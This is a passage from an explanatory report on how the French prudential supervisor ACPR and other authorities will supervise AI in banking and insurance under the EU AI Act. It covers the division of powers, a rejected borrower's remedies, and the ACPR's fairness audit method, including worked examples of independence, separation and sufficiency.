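The European Central Bank (ECB) has no power to enforce the AI Act. But Article 74(7) requires national authorities that supervise banks in the eurozone's common supervisory system to report to it, without delay, anything they find during market surveillance that may matter for prudential supervision. If the ACPR found that a large bank's scoring model badly underestimated defaults, it would have to tell the ECB. A finding that the model treated women unequally might matter less to the ECB, unless it exposed the bank to large fines or revealed poor management.

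Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Systems under Article 74(6) that financial institutions provide are an exception and stay with the national authority.

In July the ACPR described the exception as covering AI systems that financial institutions "use". The adopted text, published later that month, refers to systems they "provide", which is narrower. If an AI company sells a bank a lending assistant built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the company and the ACPR supervises the bank's use of the assistant. If the bank builds the assistant on another company's model, the ACPR supervises the bank as both provider and user.

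When the ACPR suspects a fault on the AI company's side, it can ask the AI Office, through France's single point of contact, to investigate. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. In the meantime, the ACPR could question how the bank uses the assistant, but it could not order the AI company to repair the assistant.

### A rejected borrower complains

One of the women the model wrongly rejected can start to challenge the decision by asking the bank for an explanation. If the decision was fully automated, or the loan officer relied heavily on the score, she can cite the GDPR and the two court rulings. For consumer credit, a revised EU directive that applies from November 2026 also gives her a right to an explanation and to human review. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to know the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision, but only where other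 EU law does not already provide it.

If the answer does not satisfy her, she can complain to several authorities:

- The ACPR can treat her complaint as evidence about the model and start the procedure described above. The AI Act does not oblige it to settle her individual case.
- The CNIL must handle a complaint about her personal data and inform her of the outcome. It can order the bank to explain the score, correct the data or stop the processing, and can fine it.
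- The Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman responsible for discrimination, can investigate and issue recommendations.

None of them can order the bank to lend her the money. To get compensation, she has to settle with the bank or go to court.

A loan officer's involvement does not change a credit-scoring model's status under the AI Act, but the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions apply only if the officer relies strongly on the score. The CNIL could therefore find that no automated decision took place while the ACPR finds that the model breaches the high-risk requirements. These findings would be compatible, but the bank and the applicant might well see them as contradictory.

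Testing for bias could bring the ACPR and the CNIL into conflict. To check whether the model also disadvantages people of a particular ethnic origin, the bank might need sensitive data that the GDPR normally forbids it to process. The amended AI Act allows such processing only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The ACPR might consider the bank's tests inadequate without the sensitive data, while the CNIL might think the bank did not need to collect it.

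The AI Act requires the two authorities to cooperate but does not say whose view prevails. The CNIL is leading work on European guidelines on how the Act and the GDPR fit together. These should help, but they were still unpublished in July. If the disagreement led to a formal decision, the bank could appeal to the Conseil d'État, which hears challenges to both authorities' decisions, but by then the bank would already have had to choose which authority to follow.

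### Whether the French scheme is too fragmented

Critics can reasonably call a scheme with seventeen authorities fragmented. A single bank would deal with several of them under the AI Act:

| What the bank's AI system does | Authority in the government's plan |
|---|---|
| Scores applicants for personal loans | ACPR |
| Ranks candidates for jobs at the bank | CNIL |
| Answers customers in a chatbot (transparency duties) | DGCCRF and Arcom |
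| Uses prohibited social scoring | DGCCRF and CNIL |

The last row could overlap with the first. If a lender scored applicants on behaviour unrelated to their finances, the ACPR might see a defective credit model while the DGCCRF or the CNIL saw a banned practice. Which view prevailed would matter to the lender, because the maximum fine for a banned practice is more than twice that for a defective model.

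The argument that firms keep their usual regulator is convincing for credit and insurance models, where a bank can use much of its existing documentation. A new AI authority would have to learn banking, and it would not replace the CNIL, whose powers come from separate EU law. The argument is weaker for a bank's other systems, or for a software company that sells the same scoring tool to lenders, employers and public bodies. Such a company has no usual regulator and could face several, so it would depend most on the DGCCRF's coordination.

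## How the ACPR is preparing to audit AI systems

In July 2026, seventeen months before the high-risk rules start to apply, the ACPR presented a roadmap for supervising AI in finance in proportion to its risks and helping firms build the right tools to control those risks.

The first objective is to develop a surveillance strategy, a method for auditing AI systems and an internal organisation to carry out the work. The strategy involves collecting information about firms' AI systems, rating their risks and deciding what to examine first. The July roadmap did not give the criteria for rating risks. The ACPR will have to be selective, because almost all banks and insurers already have AI in production, according to a 2025 ACPR survey that Beau cited in September in *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

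The audit method has four priority areas:

- performance and robustness, or whether a system predicts well and keeps doing so when conditions change;
- explainability, or whether people can understand why it produced a result;
- fairness between groups of customers;
- cybersecurity and privacy.

The ACPR thinks fairness is probably the newest of these topics for its staff. Bank capital rules already require statistical models to predict well, and inspectors already check firms' computer security. The ACPR expects firms to be able to prove that they meet the requirements, while its auditors check that the controls work.

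### Staff, partners and earlier work

The technology risk surveillance unit (SRT), part of the ACPR's directorate for innovation, data and technological risks (DIDRIT), is in charge. At a meeting in July, the ACPR gave no staffing or budget figures for AI supervision. The CNIL said its own AI unit had seven people, five of them scientists or engineers.

The ACPR plans to draw on PEReN, a state unit that provides data science expertise to regulators; ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; and Inria, the national computer science research institute. It also plans to draw on INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which brings together those three bodies and LNE, the national testing laboratory. INESIA aims to produce tools and protocols that market surveillance authorities can use directly.

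The ACPR has worked on AI since 2018. In 2019 it began exploratory work with a few firms on money-laundering controls, credit scoring and customer protection, which led to its 2020 discussion paper, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*. In 2021 it held a "Tech Sprint", a short practical event, on explainability.

### Disparity, bias and discrimination

*Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper dated 1 July 2026, is the most detailed published part of the audit method. Chhun, Fliche and Uri work in the ACPR's technology risk team, and staff from Inria, PEReN and the CNIL reviewed the text. The paper does not commit the ACPR to an official position, but it is the best available guide to what an ACPR auditor might ask.

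The paper draws partly on workshops that the ACPR held with volunteer banks and insurers in 2025. These firms were probably among the most advanced, but their work on fairness was recent and limited.

Chhun and colleagues distinguish three terms:

- A disparity is a systematic difference between groups in a model's behaviour, outputs or performance. For example, a model that uses income will score groups with different incomes differently.
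- A bias is a disparity that departs systematically from a stated standard, such as equal accuracy for men and women.
- Discrimination is a bias that is unacceptable given the context, the harm, the rights affected and the law.

An auditor can measure a disparity with statistics alone. To find that the disparity is a bias, the auditor must also choose and justify a standard, and a finding of discrimination requires a legal judgement as well. A firm can adopt stricter standards than the law requires, but a supervisor has to rely on the law.

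Auditors can also check whether a disparity comes from the model or from the data. If one group defaults 2 percentage points more often than another but the model predicts a gap of 5 points, the model has amplified the difference, and the firm should look at how it trained the model or uses the outputs. If the model also predicts a gap of 2 points, the firm should look first at the data.

### Why removing gender is not enough

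Firms have long tried to prevent discrimination by removing sensitive variables from their models, an approach known as "fairness through unawareness". It fails when the remaining variables act as proxies for the removed ones. For example, postcode, type of phone and spending habits can together reveal a good deal about a person's ethnic origin.

In July the ACPR showed a motor insurance example from Charpentier (2024), in which 8.94% of men and 8.20% of women made a claim. A logistic regression estimated claim frequency without using gender. With only two variables, its estimates already differed markedly between men and women, and with about ten it almost reconstructed gender.

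Chhun and colleagues blame the failure of this approach largely on modern AI, which can combine many more variables. But the example uses logistic regression, which some lenders want to keep outside the AI Act, so simpler models can have the same problem.

EU law already restricts insurers' use of gender. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against different premiums and benefits for men and women, even where statistics support them. The ban took effect in December 2012. In principle, it also covers proxies for gender, unless the insurer can justify them. According to the Commission, a motor insurer may use engine size but not the driver's height, because only engine size is directly related to risk.

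Chhun and colleagues interpret the ruling as restricting which variables a model can use, so women and men can still pay different premiums on average if the insurer uses relevant and proportionate risk factors. An auditor who found such a difference would therefore have to examine the variables behind it before concluding that the insurer had broken the law.

### Three definitions of fairness

Chhun and colleagues focus on fairness between groups. Individual fairness, the alternative, means treating similar people similarly, but it requires an objective measure of similarity, which is hard to find in practice.

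Measures of group fairness fall into three main families. In the formulas below, A is the applicant's group, Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and Ŷ is 1 if the model approves the loan and 0 if it refuses.

- **Independence** means that the model approves the same share of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2).
- **Separation** means that it approves the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group, and the same share of the others: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 0 and y = 1.
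- **Sufficiency** means that a decision is equally reliable for each group. The same share of approved applicants would repay, and the same share of rejected ones: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = d, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = d, A = 2), for d = 0 and d = 1.

The bank in the earlier example, which rejected 20% of creditworthy women and 10% of creditworthy men, fails on separation.

Two hypothetical groups each have 100 applicants, with 80 creditworthy people in the first and 50 in the second. A model approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants and 20% of the others in each group.

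| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 72 of 80 | 45 of 50 |
| Other applicants approved | 4 of 20 | 10 of 50 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 55% |
| Creditworthy share of those approved | about 95% | about 82% |
| Creditworthy share of those rejected | about 33% | about 11% |

The model satisfies separation exactly, but not independence or sufficiency. If p is the creditworthy share of a group, the group's approval rate is 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), and the creditworthy share of those approved is 0.9p divided by that rate. Both differ between the groups because p is 0.8 in one and 0.5 in the other.

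The bank could equalise approvals by accepting 76 people from each group, but the second group has only 50 creditworthy applicants, so at least 26 of that group's loans would go to people who would not repay. It could instead pursue sufficiency, which requires approved applicants to be equally likely to be creditworthy in both groups, and likewise for rejected applicants. In an example by Chhun and colleagues with the same two groups, 95% of approved applicants and 20% of rejected applicants are creditworthy in each group, but the model approves 95% of creditworthy applicants in the first group and only 76% in the second.

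When groups have different shares of creditworthy people, no useful real-world model can satisfy more than one of the three criteria. Theoretical exceptions include a perfect model, which satisfies separation and sufficiency, and a model that approves people at random, which satisfies independence and separation.

This conflict was central to a well-known dispute in the United States over COMPAS, an algorithm that some courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high risk. Supporters replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be right because ProPublica was measuring separation and the supporters were measuring sufficiency.

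An auditor therefore has to choose a norm before calling a model biased. A bank's claim that it "tested for bias" means little unless the bank specifies the measure, because an auditor using another measure can reach the opposite conclusion from the same data.

### Choosing a measure

Chhun and colleagues find no requirement for independence in French or EU financial law, and consider it unsuitable when groups differ substantially in risk. They leave the choice between sufficiency and separation to the firm, depending on its data, its policy and the errors it most wants to avoid. Sufficiency suits a lender mainly concerned about bad loans, while separation suits one that wants to avoid refusing people who would repay. The second aim is closer to the AI Act's concern with access to credit.

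This flexibility is reasonable across many kinds of product, but it lets a firm choose the measure on which its model looks best. A lender also has a commercial reason to prefer sufficiency, since it already wants a given score to mean the same risk for everyone. An auditor could reduce this problem by asking for results on all three measures and a written reason for the choice. Chhun and colleagues consider it useful to look at several measures but do not require it.

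Separation has practical problems too. A bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it has to estimate this, using methods that have had mixed success. Separation also usually requires different score thresholds for different groups. If a bank approved women at a lower score than men, two people with the same estimated risk could receive different decisions because of their gender, which might itself be unlawful discrimination.

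### What firms would have to test and correct

Chhun and colleagues argue that firms should not leave fairness to data scientists, because fairness involves choices about strategy and risk. They suggest that the board approve a written policy and receive regular reports, and that the firm's existing model validation and internal audit teams check the results. Firms should continue monitoring after launch, since customers and data change.

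They do not set a universal threshold for an unacceptable gap. The best-known candidate is the American "four-fifths rule", under which an approval rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination. The model in the table satisfies separation but fails this test, because an approval rate of 55% is about 72% of the highest rate, 76%. The rule can also miss large gaps when most people get a loan. A lender that rejected 1% of men and 15% of women would pass, because the approval rate for women (85%) would be about 86% of the rate for men (99%).

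Without a fixed threshold, firms have to consider the size of the gap, its practical effects and how certain they are of it. The last of these is harder than it may seem. With only 100 applicants in each group, the 21-point gap in approval rates has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 34 points. Chhun and colleagues ask firms to report:

- a confidence interval for every measure;
- how much the results vary when the firm trains its own model again from different random starting points;
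- the smallest gap that the test could have detected, wherever it found no significant difference.

The last figure matters because a test on a small group can easily miss a real bias. It is also common for tests to find a bias that doesn't exist. If a firm tests a perfectly fair model on 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap by luck.

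Firms should at least compare groups by one characteristic at a time, such as gender or age. The paper encourages them to combine characteristics where they have enough data, because a model could treat women fairly overall but disadvantage women under 25. In the workshops, firms almost always tested only one characteristic. Combining two or three should be feasible for most firms, since they collect data on few such characteristics.

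Data on a firm's own customers can also be misleading. If an insurer accepted only men, its pricing could appear fair between the sexes because its data would include no women to compare.

If a firm finds a bias, it has three families of correction:

| When the firm intervenes | What it changes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The data, for example by giving an underrepresented group more weight | May remove information that helps prediction |
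| During training | The model's objective, for example by penalising unequal error rates | Requires access to the data and the training process |
| After training | The scores or decision thresholds | Often means treating groups differently in the open |

A bank that buys a model from a vendor may only be able to use the third. A correction can also improve results for one group, such as women, while making them worse for another, such as older applicants, so firms should recheck results for other groups afterwards.

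### Using sensitive data to detect bias

To compare groups, a firm has to know who belongs to each. This is usually simple for gender and age. The law prohibits discrimination on both grounds, but neither is "sensitive data" under the GDPR, and most firms in the workshops already collected both. A bank can therefore test its credit model for bias against women without a special exemption.

The GDPR generally bans the processing of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus extended this exception to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, when using the data is strictly necessary.

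Firms must also protect the data, limit access to them, avoid reusing or sharing them, and delete them when no longer needed. The CNIL explained in July that the wider exception permits these tests but does not extend the duty to look for bias beyond high-risk systems.

Banks may not have the data that the exception would let them use. Most of the firms the ACPR interviewed collected only gender, age and place of residence, plus health data for some types of insurance. A bank that wanted to test for ethnic bias might have to ask its customers for information that French institutions have traditionally avoided collecting, and those who chose to answer might not be representative.

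### The consultation

The ACPR's *Discussion paper "Algorithmic Fairness in the Financial Sector" Consultation questionnaire* (2026) contained 24 questions, with answers due by 30 September. The ACPR asked how to choose measures and thresholds, whether firms need to collect more sensitive data, and what legal risks arise from treating groups differently to correct a bias. Firms in the workshops had wanted supervisors to clarify the rules on most of these points.

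The ACPR promised a summary by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have published one by early December, and replies from industry or civil society do not appear to be public either. In *Intelligence artificielle* (2019), the ACPR reported on 36 written replies to its first AI consultation. They came from banks, insurers, technology suppliers, consultancies and foreign central banks, among others.

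### Explainability

The ACPR divides explainability into producing an explanation and communicating it so that the intended audience understands it. Producing one often involves approximating how the model behaves, either overall or in a particular case. The ACPR believes that people too often treat explainability as purely technical and neglect communication.

Different audiences need different explanations. A list of 200 variables and their weights might help an auditor find out whether the model used a proxy for gender, but would be useless to most borrowers.

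Explanations can also mislead. For example, a tool might attribute a loan refusal to the applicant's short time in their job when the model relied mainly on a combination of postcode and spending. The loan officer might find the reason plausible and stop questioning the score. An audit would therefore have to check whether the explanation reflects what the model relied on and whether it helps people notice errors.

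The ACPR planned to hold one-to-one workshops with volunteer firms from summer 2026, each covering one or more AI systems already in use. It is also reviewing the research and taking part in European working groups. It plans to publish a discussion paper on explainability in the last quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027.

### Generative AI

The fairness measures above need a clear decision and an outcome to compare it with, such as whether a borrower repaid. Neither exists when a language model answers a customer's question. Many answers could be acceptable, the customer usually does not state their gender or origin, and any harm depends on how someone uses the text.

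Chhun and colleagues propose three kinds of test for these systems. An auditor can look for stereotyped associations inside the model, but this requires access that banks rarely have when they rent a model from another company. The auditor can also test the model's answers to a wide range of prompts, for instance by changing only the applicant's name in otherwise identical loan files. Finally, if the output feeds into a decision, the auditor can apply standard fairness measures to the whole process.

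Testing a model's answers alone is not enough, because training it to behave well can hide a bias that reappears with longer or unusual prompts. Using a second language model to judge the first is also unreliable, since both may share the same bias. For lending, the most useful tests for the ACPR are probably those that measure who gets the loan. According to Chhun and colleagues, generative AI is not yet widely used for financial decisions that raise major fairness concerns.

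### What is still missing

Under this roadmap, the ACPR has not yet published papers on the other three audit areas as detailed as the one on fairness. It planned another industry meeting for autumn 2026, but no record of one appears to be public.

The most important missing documents are the harmonised standards that CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing. These turn the AI Act's general requirements into technical specifications on subjects including risk management, data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published its reference, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

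The standards were behind schedule and still unavailable in July. They may not settle the fairness questions, because they are meant for every sector and are unlikely to address problems specific to finance. The Commission had also not yet issued its guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems.

The high-risk requirements will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are not ready. Without them, a bank would have to decide for itself what counts as adequate testing for bias, and the ACPR would have to judge that decision against the general wording of the Act.
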